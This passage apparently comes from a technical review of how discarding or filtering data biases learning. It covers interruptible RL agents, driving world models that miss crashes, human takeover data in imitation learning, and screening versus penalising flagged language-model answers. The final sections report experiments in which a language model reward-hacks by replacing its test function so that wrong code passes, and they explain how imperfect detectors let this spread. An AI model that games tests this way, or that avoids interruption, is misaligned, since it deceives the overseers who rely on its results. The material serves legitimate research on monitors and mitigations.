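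No method got both grid tasks right. A rule that ignores a human's interruption also ignores the loss of control caused by whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can avoid this problem by choosing how to record each kind of event. If they record the action the agent selected before the whisky altered it, Q-learning treats the random movement as part of the environment and learns to avoid drinking.

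Agents that keep getting caught are arguably preferable, despite their low reward, because their failed attempts show the overseer that the reward is faulty. This benefit disappears if a cleaning rule deletes the aborted episodes before anyone studies them.

### When removing interrupted steps works

Removing some of the data can be safe under narrower conditions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies several agents that learn at the same time, such as two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control to brake, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Since braking slows both cars, Bob's car can earn more reward by following too closely, which stops Adam from interrupting.

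When agents can't observe each other's actions, Q-learning no longer prevents interruptions from biasing what they learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. If interruptions repeatedly force the second agent to play 1, the first agent rarely earns a reward for playing 0. It has no record of the interruptions, so it learns a lower value for 0 than it would have without them.

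Their remedy is to signal every interruption to all the agents and remove each time step in which any agent was interrupted. They prove that, for a given situation and action of its own, each agent then has the same chances of each reward and next situation in the remaining data as it would have had without interruptions. The proof requires that, given the current situation and everyone's actions, the chance that a step contains an interruption does not depend on what follows. Every possible result of those actions then has the same chance of staying in the data.

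If the developers instead remove every step that leads into a situation where interruptions happen, the bias returns, because the other possible results of the same actions appear more likely than they are. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with the same counterexample as Orseau and Armstrong.

Their method also removes much less data than deleting whole episodes. At the fork, it would keep the step into the empty branch and remove only the steps under human control. The data would still show that action a leads to the empty branch half the time. The agent would have to learn that branch's value from the visits where the interruption did not take effect, which is one reason the proof requires some interruptions to fail.

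The same approach would suit random spot checks on a test car, where the safety driver takes over at preset times. For safety stops, the developers would have to keep the step that led into danger and remove only what came after. The proof also covers only agents that store a separate value for each situation and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into.

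### Cutting the episode and estimating the rest

Truncation raises the question of what value to assign to the point where the recording stops. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for training episodes that end because time runs out. Many learning programs treat such an ending as if no further reward were possible. Pardo and colleagues instead add the estimated value of the last situation, a step known as bootstrapping. If r is the last reward, s' is the situation reached and v(s') is its estimated value, the update aims for:

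- r, if the environment itself ended the episode, for example because a robot fell over
- r + γ × v(s'), if the episode stopped for any other reason

In a small grid world, one goal gave a reward of 50 and another gave 20, each move subtracted 1, and an episode lasted only three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal. With bootstrapping, the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal even when reaching it took longer than a training episode. A simulated hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found that the same change significantly improved results on simulated walking tasks, especially those in which episodes often reached the time limit.

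Pardo and colleagues state that the method is valid for any early ending that the environment did not cause, which would include a human takeover. The method avoids treating the takeover as the end of all reward. Treating it that way can teach an agent to avoid interruptions if it would otherwise have received more reward, or to seek them if every further step brings a penalty.

However, the method needs reliable estimates, which are much easier to get for a time limit than for a safety stop. A time limit can end an episode anywhere, so other episodes will often pass through the same situation and show what comes next. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting points to make this more likely. A safety stop occurs mostly in dangerous situations, and if a situation always triggers one, no episode continues from there.

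At the fork, let v be the agent's estimate for the empty branch, on the same scale as the payoffs. The branch's true value is zero. Action a appears to be worth γ × (1/3 + v/2), so the agent will wrongly prefer it if v is above 1/3. If a human interrupts every visit, no recorded reward can correct a wrong estimate, and the agent's choice depends on its initial estimates or on what it has learned in other situations.

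The junction has a similar problem. When the car pushed in front of another car that kept its speed, every attempt that wasn't stopped ended well, so an estimate based on those attempts makes the situation look safe. The developers could instead penalize each stop, as the planner with the full record did, and the car would learn to wait. But this makes the stop part of the task, so the car would also benefit from any other way of preventing stops, which safe interruptibility was meant to rule out.

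The two aims conflict less in theory than they do for a self-driving car. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen a correct reward, so an agent that is sometimes left uninterrupted will learn from experience how bad the results are. Nobody would let a test car hit a cyclist to teach it about the danger, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

### Luck mistaken for skill

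Some methods select episodes by their results even when nobody has deleted anything. Decision Transformer, for example, copies what happened in episodes that reached the requested score. Paster and colleagues point out that this works well in a deterministic environment, where repeating the same actions gives the same result. In a random environment, actions that succeeded once may have done so only by chance.

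Paster and colleagues also explain that the problem can go unnoticed because most standard tests for learning from recorded data, including simulated walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, unlike driving a car or holding a conversation. They therefore built three tasks with random outcomes and compared Decision Transformer with CQL, which estimates the values of actions, and with their own method, ESPER. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

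| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling problem | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER first sorts the episodes into groups. It trains the grouping so that an episode's group helps to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's random events. In the gambling problem, a group might contain all the episodes in which the agent took the same gamble, whether it won or lost. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average score, so a lucky win gets the same label as a loss in the same group. Finally, it trains the policy to match a requested average.

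The gambling result is strong evidence for the role of luck, since Decision Transformer averaged about zero when a guaranteed reward of 1 was available. The Connect Four result is harder to interpret. CQL scored below Decision Transformer there, so the methods must differ in other ways too. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

ESPER could not repair a dataset from which developers had already removed the failures. When the gamble with an average payoff of −2.5 does not return 1, it must lose 6 on average. If developers delete those losses, the group average rises to 1, the same as for the safe action. CQL would have the same problem because it also learns a gamble's value from the recorded results.

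### Driving models that miss collisions

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests whether models trained on ordinary traffic can predict an imminent crash. The researchers examined two existing world models, Vista and GEM, which take a camera image and a planned path for the car and generate a short video of what would follow. They chose 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos, in which the filming car was involved in the collision. They started the predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. The models received the car's actual path but no information on how other road users would move.

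The researchers also built a new model and trained it on videos of both routine driving and accidents. They then checked every generated video for a collision, with the model names hidden and the order shuffled.

| | Vista | GEM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real collisions predicted 0.5 seconds ahead (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions in uneventful clips from MM-AU (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
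| False collisions in routine driving from another dataset (100 clips) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

Ordinary uncertainty about the future cannot explain the low scores of Vista and GEM, because half a second before impact there is little time for anything else to happen. Their videos most often avoided the crash by making the filming car leave the path it had been given, for example by slowing down. In other videos, the vehicle ahead moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These outcomes made up nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. Sometimes the other road user changed course or disappeared. In one scene, a van that hit the car in reality vanished from Vista's video, and in another, GEM made the car in front accelerate away.

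The accelerating car resembles those in the retained junction data, where other drivers seem to make room. The prediction also fails when it shows the filming car leaving the path being tested. A planner testing what happens if the car keeps going then gets a prediction for a car that brakes, and may choose the dangerous path.

The new model produced false collisions on 4 of 50 uneventful MM-AU clips, compared with 1 of 50 for each of the other models. That difference is only three clips, and the new model's rate is still low given that crash clips made up 41% of its training samples, after the researchers repeated clips of turns to balance the manoeuvres. The low rate also shows that the model had not simply learned to expect a crash in any video that looked like MM-AU footage.

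The researchers next tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. A world model generated a video for each path, and a fixed formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort. The paths chosen with Vista had an average benchmark score of 0.637, and those chosen with the new model had 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. Since the failed paths each scored below 0.2, these averages imply that Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58% to 66% of the scenes and the new model in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

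In the last test, someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van, which a human drove at low speed. In some trials the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers later took five images from before each crossing and five from the van's response. They used each world model to choose between continuing and braking for each image, and counted the driver's own action as correct. Neither model had trained on these recordings.

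Before the dummy started to cross, choices based on Vista were correct for all 30 images, and those based on the new model were correct for 27. All three errors were early braking in the last image before a crossing. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model led to braking in all 30 cases, but Vista led to braking in only 9. In one crossing case, the formula scored continuing at 0.06 and braking at 0.98 using the new model's videos, but continuing at 0.75 and braking at 0.59 using Vista's.

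The 60 images come from only six trials, so they are far from independent. The new model also did not control the van. It takes about 23 seconds to generate each video, much too slow for live driving.

Crashes are missing from routine driving data because they are rare, dangerous to stage and usually averted. The results show what can happen when recorded dangers almost always end safely. They don't measure the effect of a deletion rule, because nobody in this study deliberately deleted flagged recordings. Such a rule could make the data even less representative, because it would also remove the recordings of averted crashes.

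The accident videos may not account for the whole improvement either. The new model's training objective gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. The researchers trained a version without this weighting, but they used it only to measure how closely vehicles and pedestrians followed prescribed movements, not how often the model predicted real collisions. Vista and GEM also differ from the new model in design and had not been trained on MM-AU footage for this comparison. To isolate the effect of the missing crashes, researchers would have to train the same model twice with the same objective, once with the accident videos and once without.

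## What imitation loses when human takeovers are thrown away

A driving world model needs recordings of danger to predict it. A model that imitates human drivers also needs them, because its own small errors lead it into situations that good driving seldom reaches. Takeover recordings contain such situations and show how a human recovered from them. Several experiments compare models trained with and without these recordings, so the harm from discarding them is easier to measure than the harm from missing crash videos.

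### How small errors compound

Suppose an imitator picks a wrong action in one of every thousand situations that an expert driver would visit. If it recovered at once from each error, it would average 0.6 wrong actions in a 600-step drive. But an error may put the car half a metre too close to the kerb, where the expert never drove, so the recordings contain no action for that position. In the worst case, the car never gets back and every later action is also wrong. The expected number of wrong actions is then about 149 in a 600-step drive, compared with 41 in a 300-step drive.

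Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two limits on this damage. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, ε the imitator's error rate and 1 the highest possible cost of a single step. Compared with the expert, the imitator's expected extra cost is at most:

- T² × ε if it trains only on the expert's recordings
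- u × T × ε, plus a constant, if it trains with their method, DAgger

The first limit includes a square because an error can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps after it. In some tasks, errors do grow this fast.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the imitator act and records the situations it reaches. An expert then labels each situation with the right action. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the imitator and repeat the cycle. ε is now the error rate in situations that the learning policies reached themselves. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert needs ten steps to recover, u is about 10, and the main term for a 600-step drive is 6. If the expert cannot recover from some errors, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

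Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game on a track without barriers. More laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data. In Super Mario Bros., an ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away.

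A team that collects more uninterrupted drives is in the same position as one that adds expert laps. *RoG-DAgger* gives the example of SimLingo, a camera-based driving model whose training data contain few near-collisions. The model often encounters them when it drives in simulation, and collisions account for about 80% of its failed routes.

A takeover episode contains the two things DAgger requires: a situation the machine reached through its own actions and an expert's response to it. Deleting the whole episode removes both. But DAgger's guarantee does not fully apply to takeovers, because it assumes that the expert labels every situation the machine reaches. In a takeover, the human shows the right action only from the moment they take control.

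### The four parts of a takeover episode

The recording of the test car and the half-hidden cyclist divides into four parts, and an imitator should not treat them all alike.

| Part | At the junction | What it can teach | Should the model copy the actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | The car approaches at a sensible speed | How to act in situations the machine reaches itself | Yes |
| Steps before the takeover | The car holds its speed towards the cyclist | Where the machine goes wrong | No, if they were mistakes |
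| Correction | The driver brakes | How to get out of the mistake | Yes, often with extra weight |
| Return to normal | The driver passes the cyclist and hands back control | When the danger is over and how to resume | Yes, apart from hesitation at the handover |

For an imitator, truncation at the takeover can be worse than deleting the whole episode, because it keeps the mistake without the correction.

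Sorting the steps is harder than it looks in the table. The log records when the driver took control, but not when the car's behaviour first became wrong. If the driver intervened unnecessarily, the steps before the takeover are good driving.

### Keeping the machine's own steps

DAgger requires a lot of work from human experts. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that a 30-second robot task with 20 commands a second would need 600 labels for every attempt. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that labeling actions without full control of the vehicle is less safe, and that people do it badly because the vehicle seems to respond late. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over and then drives. It outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving.

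HG-DAgger adds only the human's steps to the training data and discards the machine's. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this can change the policy so much that it starts making new mistakes in situations where nobody has corrected it. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, draws half of each training batch from the human's steps and half from the machine's.

They compared the methods on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. One operator worked on inserting a rod into a ring, and three worked on loading a coffee machine. Each operator started with 30 complete demonstrations and then supervised the robot for three rounds, until the recorded takeovers contained about as many human steps as the demonstrations. For comparison, the operators also recorded new complete demonstrations with the same number of steps.

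| Training data | Rod and ring | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers, human steps only | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers, all steps with equal weight | 74.7% | not tested |
| Takeovers, half human and half machine steps | 87.3% | 87.5% |

A team that discarded every takeover and collected nothing else would get the success rates in the top row. If it put the same human effort into clean demonstrations, its success rates would still be 11 to 23 points lower than with the balanced use of takeovers. But on the rod task, two of the three ways of using takeovers did no better than extra demonstrations.

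The methods in the table also collected different data, because each robot made its own mistakes. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore trained the balanced method on the takeovers collected with HG-DAgger. It reached 87.3% on the rod task and 85.6% on the coffee machine, so most of its lead comes from how it uses the robot's steps. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best version of the policy saved during each training run.

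Balanced sampling still teaches the robot to copy the mistakes that led to each takeover. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that avoids this by giving zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Those actions cover about two seconds, the operator's typical reaction time. Sirius also gives human corrections half of the total weight. When the researchers weighted the pre-takeover actions like any other robot actions, success fell on both simulated tasks. The full system beat intervention-weighted regression on all four tasks, two of them on a real robot.

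The same study includes a test that is close to deleting takeover episodes. To save storage, the researchers kept only 500 runs for each of two simulated tasks, out of more than 3,000 for one and more than 1,600 for the other. Dropping the runs with the fewest interventions worked as well as or better than training on everything, and learning was twice as fast. Dropping the runs with the most interventions, or dropping runs at random, did worse than keeping everything. Because the subset that worked best also contained the most human steps, the test can't show whether the benefit came from the difficult situations or from human control.

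Even a dataset that keeps every takeover episode may contain no failed runs. In Liu and colleagues' study, the human rescued every run that was going wrong, so all the recorded runs ended in success. The researchers found that a reinforcement learner struggled to estimate the value of actions from such data, even with a small penalty for the steps before each takeover.

### Learning from the mistake itself

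Giving a mistake zero weight in training stops the model from copying it but doesn't teach the model to avoid it. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also trains a driving model to avoid mistakes, using the CARLA simulator. The expert, a program with perfect information about the traffic, takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the model's.

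Training has two stages. The model first imitates the expert's takeovers along with the original demonstrations. It then learns to prefer the expert's action to its own most likely action in the same situation, by reducing this loss:

−log σ(0.1 × log[p(expert's action) / p(model's action)] − 0.1)

Here p is the probability the model gives to an action, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the expert's action becomes more likely relative to the model's action. If the two actions are the same, the model's action needs no correction.

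The original model completed 25.4% of the test routes in time and without a violation. One round of imitation raised this to 29.8%, one round of preference training to 33.2%, and the two together to 34.9%. Four rounds of both raised it to 40.8%. Imitation made the expert's action more likely but did little to suppress the model's original action. The comparison does not include a model trained longer on the original demonstrations, so some of the gain could come from extra training.

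*RoG-DAgger* gives the steps before a takeover new actions to copy. In one set of runs, the expert takes over only after a collision or traffic violation, so the recording includes the lead-up. For each earlier step, the method tests several paths and speeds in a short simulation and uses one that would have avoided the collision. The usual expert program was not good enough to supply these actions, because it mostly responds to danger by braking along its planned path, and some of its actions would still have ended in a crash.

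This training raised SimLingo's success rate on the same test routes from 67.3% to 73.3%. Without the steps before the takeover, the success rate was about 67.7%. The expert's driving after the takeover therefore improved the success rate very little by itself, although it raised a broader driving score from 85.1 to 87.8. The result without the earlier steps comes from a single trained model, and the original model's success rate varied by about two points between runs.

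In one test scene, a fire truck was already visible as it approached a junction from the side. SimLingo kept accelerating and hit the truck. After the new training, the model braked and moved to the left. The researchers suggest that the original training data contained mainly successful crossings.

*FailPoint-X*, a robot study, found less benefit from using mistakes as negative examples. It compared a policy that copied successful human recoveries with one that also learned from the failed attempts before them and used estimated values to decide which actions to favour. Their recovery rates were 51.9% and 53.5% respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 5.1 percentage points, so the failed attempts may have added nothing. The two policies also differed in training method, so the effect of the failed attempts is hard to isolate.

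### Takeovers that come late or without need

Unlike human drivers, the expert programs in CARLA react at once and never lose patience. At 10 metres per second, a driver who reacts two seconds late lets the car travel another 20 metres towards a cyclist. A model that copies the whole recording will learn to hold its speed over those 20 metres and then brake hard. When a driver takes over needlessly, treating the steps before the takeover as mistakes discourages good driving.

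Ren and colleagues measured what happens when a model simply copies real takeover recordings. They rebuilt 596 scenes from takeovers not used in training and let each model drive in them while the other traffic followed its recorded path. The table gives success rates for the 587 scenes that ran correctly on every model.

| Type of scene | Deployed model | Copies the recordings | Learns from revised paths |
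|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Even simply copying the takeovers beats discarding them, at least in scenes like these. Copying was slightly worse than the deployed model in two types of scene, by about five cases out of 245 for cut-ins and one out of 49 for obstacles. These differences are consistent with harm from late corrections, but too small to prove it. All the test scenes come from takeovers, so the results don't show whether ordinary driving got better or worse.

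To account for late reactions, the revised paths shift the human's correction earlier by up to 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. An earlier swerve may leave the road, so the method also includes variations of the model's own plans as candidates. A separate scoring model then ranks all the candidates. It was trained to give higher scores to paths close to the recorded driving, but to give the recorded path a lower score in the six seconds before a takeover.

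Timing appears to account for much of the gain. When Ren and colleagues allowed corrections to move by only half a second, success fell to 75.3%, the same as simple copying. The choice of which recordings to change also mattered. The method replaced about a third of the recorded paths in the six seconds before a takeover, while a less selective version replaced 78% and scored two points lower.

The deployed model's 70.9% may also be weak evidence that some takeovers were needless, since a driver had intervened in all of these scenes. But the tests mainly checked for collisions, so a car that missed its turn could pass even though the driver would have had a good reason to take over.

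Premature takeovers can bias the data even if every correction is perfect. When the expert steps in early, the model never reaches the most dangerous situations, so the recordings don't show how to handle them. To avoid this, *RoG-DAgger* delays the takeover until normal braking would no longer prevent a collision but another manoeuvre still could. The researchers tested this rule on drives without takeovers. In drives that ended in a collision, 82% of its first alarms came in the last two seconds before impact, compared with 51% for the best alternative, which assumes all vehicles keep their speed.

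A comparison method whose takeovers were triggered more easily collected about three times as many samples as *RoG-DAgger*, but its success rate was six points lower. Giving it *RoG-DAgger*'s improved expert didn't help. The researchers suspect that its early takeovers kept the model out of situations where better advice would have mattered, though they did not test this directly.

### Which recoveries enter the data

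When operators choose when to step in, their habits affect which situations the data contain. Liu and colleagues, who tested Sirius with one operator per task, warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. Their two-second window would also leave some mistakes in the data if the operator were slower, and remove good actions if the operator were nervous.

*FailPoint-X* removes the operator's choice of when to take over. A single robot policy first attempts simulated household and desk tasks, such as placing a mug on a shelf. For each failure, a person marks the earliest moment it may have begun and a moment by which it has certainly happened, usually half a second to two seconds apart. A program then picks ten random starting points between them. The simulator restores the exact scene at each point, and the operator tries to complete the task from there.

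This design allows a cleaner test of discarding takeovers than most designs do. One copy of the policy trained on 2,320 human recoveries, and another trained for the same number of updates on the original demonstrations. The researchers then started both copies from 240 new failures.

| Policy | Recovers from a failure | Succeeds from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 22.2% | 43.9% |
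| More training on demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Training on recoveries only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Training on both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training on takeovers improved recovery by 29 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 45). Further training on demonstrations did not improve recovery, so extra training cannot explain the gain. The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the human's actions and how much from mere exposure to failures, and it used only one operator and one training run for each method.

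The loss from normal starts shows what can happen when a model learns only from corrections. Part of the loss came from slow movement. Using a hand-held controller, the operator moved the robot more slowly than in the original demonstrations, and the policy copied this pace. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 took at least 10% longer than the average demonstration, and many other attempts ran out of time. Training on both corrections and demonstrations recovered almost half of the loss under the main time limit, but very little under a stricter one.

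The researchers also filtered the recoveries. The main log contains 2,799 attempts, of which they accepted 2,400. In 309 others the operator gave up, and in 71 the operator completed the task but discarded the recording. The accepted data therefore make recovery look certain, which would mislead a model that estimates the chance of success.

The rules did protect the mix of situations. After a failed attempt, the operator tried again from the same starting point until one recovery succeeded, so difficult starting points kept their share of the data. This works only if the operator can eventually succeed. In one task, putting a bottle on a rack and closing a drawer, two attempts from the same point ran out of time and the researchers stopped collecting. The training set has no recoveries from that task at its two highest difficulty levels.

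## Dropping or penalising flagged responses in reinforcement learning of language models

A takeover recording shows what the human did instead of the machine, but when a filter flags a language model's answer during reinforcement learning, developers usually have no better answer to copy. They can instead change the reward to penalise the flagged answer, or screen the answer, which means leaving it out of the update. Neither option rewards the flagged answer. A large enough penalty also makes flagged answers less likely, whereas the effect of screening depends on the baseline, the number that the training method subtracts from each reward.

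### What dropping leaves out of the update

For a single prompt, p is the keep probability (the chance that an answer is not flagged), m is the average reward of the unflagged answers, and c is the baseline. Training makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward minus c. The symbol ∇ before a quantity means the change in the model's parameters that raises that quantity fastest.

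If developers drop the flagged answers, only the unflagged ones contribute. Their rewards push along ∇(p × m), because p × m is the average reward the model collects from unflagged answers. The baseline takes away c × ∇p. The average update is therefore:

∇(p × m) − c × ∇p = p × ∇m + (m − c) × ∇p

The first term improves the unflagged answers. The second changes how often the filter flags the model's answers, and it disappears if c equals m. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for answers that run into a length limit. It averages over only the kept answers, which divides the whole update by p without changing its direction.

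Now suppose the developers keep the flagged answers and give each of them a fixed reward f. The update becomes:

p × ∇m + (m − f) × ∇p

The baseline no longer matters, because the method subtracts it from every answer's reward and the model cannot make all its answers more likely at once. A penalty therefore lowers the flag rate whenever it sets f below m.

For example, a model might solve a programming problem correctly in 25% of its answers, fail in 50% and cheat in 25%. Correct answers and cheats earn 1, failures earn 0, and the filter flags every cheat. Then p is 0.75 and m is 1/3.

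| Treatment of the flagged answers | Factor in front of ∇p |
|---|---|
| Dropped, baseline is the average of the kept answers (1/3) | 0 |
| Dropped, no baseline | +1/3 |
| Dropped, baseline is the average of all answers, cheats included (1/2) | −1/6 |
| Kept, with a reward of −1 | +4/3 |

The third row shows what happens when a team removes the cheating responses from the update but forgets to remove their rewards from the average. Those rewards raise the baseline, so honest answers score too low against it and become less likely on balance. This pushes the model towards cheating, even though no cheating response enters the update directly.

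The flag rate can still change when flagged responses are given a factor of zero. One network produces all the answers, so a change that improves the unflagged ones can also make flagged ones more or less common. Screening with the first baseline has no mechanism to correct this drift.

### Fine-tuning on kept answers as reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers corresponds to the second row. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning as a policy-gradient method in which every example has a reward of 1 and the baseline is zero. If every kept answer has a reward of 1, m is always 1 and ∇m is zero, so the update is just ∇p. Fine-tuning a model on its own unflagged answers therefore initially lowers the flag rate. The imitator at the junction became more cautious for the same reason.

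Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, generalise the connection by showing that fine-tuning on curated examples maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when the reward is sparse, for example 1 for a kept answer and 0 otherwise. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the steps. Let R be the reward for an answer, and let u be the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old model, which wrote it. The new model's expected reward is the average of u × R over the old model's answers. Since u is never smaller than 1 + log u, this average is at least as large as the average of (1 + log u) × R. Training can change only one part of that expression, the average log-probability of the kept answers, which is what fine-tuning maximises.

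The bound is tight while the two models are similar. It is 1.095 at u = 1.1, but only 2.6 at u = 5. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that this gap grows as the model moves away from the one that supplied the data. Qin and Springenberg address this by weighting the kept answers by u, which brings the method closer to reinforcement learning. With this change, they reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

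Rejection sampling, which draws many answers and fine-tunes on those that pass a check, works the same way. All these methods make a flagged answer less likely only by raising the probability of the kept answers, not by penalising the flagged answer directly. The kept answers can still have traits that the filter does not test for.

### When most of a group is missing

Much of the current reinforcement learning for language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, and the method compares them with one another. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours it:

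advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group of 16 contains the same mix as before: 4 correct answers, 8 failures and 4 cheats.

| Treatment of the cheats | Correct | Failed | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Dropped before computing the average | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Reward lowered to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
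| Reward lowered to −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

With no treatment, the model learns to cheat as readily as it learns to solve the problem. Dropping the cheats ends that, but they then go unpenalised, while honest failures have a negative advantage. A reward of 0 treats cheats and failures the same. Only the treatment in the last row teaches the model that cheating is worse than failing.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dropping flagged answers makes this more likely. If one in five of a model's unflagged answers is correct, a full group of 16 has identical rewards about 3% of the time, compared with 41% when four answers are left and 68% when two are left. A single remaining answer has no others to be compared with. The model therefore learns less from prompts on which it misbehaves more often, because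 more of its answers are flagged.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a guide to small-scale training, devotes a chapter to this collapse of advantages when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *DAPO* replaces uninformative groups by sampling more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. In its step-by-step comparison, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. A team could refill a screened batch in the same way, but this would favour prompts whose responses the filter seldom flags, so difficult prompts would become rarer, as dense traffic did in the retained driving data.

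### Perfect labels in a short test

The most direct comparison of screening and penalties comes from two rounds of experiments. Wong, Engels and Nanda published the first, a benchmark, in December 2025 and built on it in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). In both, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote programs for medium and hard problems from the coding site LeetCode. A function named in the prompt tested each program. A deliberate flaw let the model include its own version of that function, which would replace the real tests and pass a wrong solution.

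In the first benchmark, the researchers trained the model for 200 steps with three random seeds per setting. Before training, the model almost never tried to replace the tests. After training with the flaw and no intervention, it cheated in about 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

The researchers then used perfect labels to identify every cheat. Penalties kept the cheating rate at about 0%, and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both also led to better programming than training in an environment without the flaw. Screening therefore seemed nearly as good as a penalty, but cheating rose slowly under screening, which the researchers had not expected with perfect labels.

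The gap widened with imperfect detectors. Across all levels of accuracy, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. But screening did less damage to the model's programming ability. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This makes sense because a false alarm under screening only removes a good answer from the update, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid it.

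In one screening run, the detector eventually flagged more than half of the answers. Removing them shrank the batch, so the few cheats the detector missed had more influence on what the model learned. Such a run can fail even though the filter removes a large majority of the cheats.

The penalty run that failed had a different problem, which was that the penalty was too small. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and another 0.5 for being valid code, and a flagged cheat lost 3 points. The simulated detector was 90% accurate, so cheating earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. On a problem the model could not solve, that was still more than the 0.5 points for an honest failure. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from every honest answer flagged by mistake.

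The later paper extends this calculation to honest attempts. If the model solves 35% of the problems and the detector wrongly penalises 10% of its honest answers, an honest attempt scores about 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.8 for cheating. By the same arithmetic, cheating scores higher if the model solves fewer than 20% of the problems. A penalty should therefore give less protection when the training problems are harder. Wong and colleagues found less cheating on easier problems even without a detector, with 60% of runs ending in reward hacking, compared with 100% on the hard set.

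### Why perfect screening failed later

In the second study, Wong and colleagues doubled training to 400 steps and used ten seeds. They counted a run as reward hacking if, at any step, cheats outnumbered correct answers or the share of correct answers fell below half its original level. With perfect screening, four of the ten runs met this definition.

Filtering with the labels had removed every cheat, but an answer counted as a cheat only if the model replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. Two related kinds of answer stayed in the data. In one, the model replaced the tests but failed even its own version. In the other, it replaced the tests and also solved the problem, so it earned the full reward. Both became common in the runs that failed, and the training gave the model no signal that replacing the tests was wrong. Once the model replaces the tests routinely,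 many of its failed solutions pass its own version and so count as cheats.

Selection bias may have helped to spread the habit of replacing the tests. Suppose the model solves 20% of the problems whether or not it replaces the tests. Out of 100 answers that replace them, 20 are correct, 60 are wrong but pass the model's own tests, and 20 fail those tests too. Screening removes the 60 wrong answers that pass, so half of the remaining 40 are correct, compared with 20% of the answers that keep the original tests.

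| | Correct among the answers that count | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests left alone | 20% | 1.1 |
| Tests replaced, cheats screened | 50% | 2.0 |
| Tests replaced, cheats penalised by 3 points | 20% | 1.1 |

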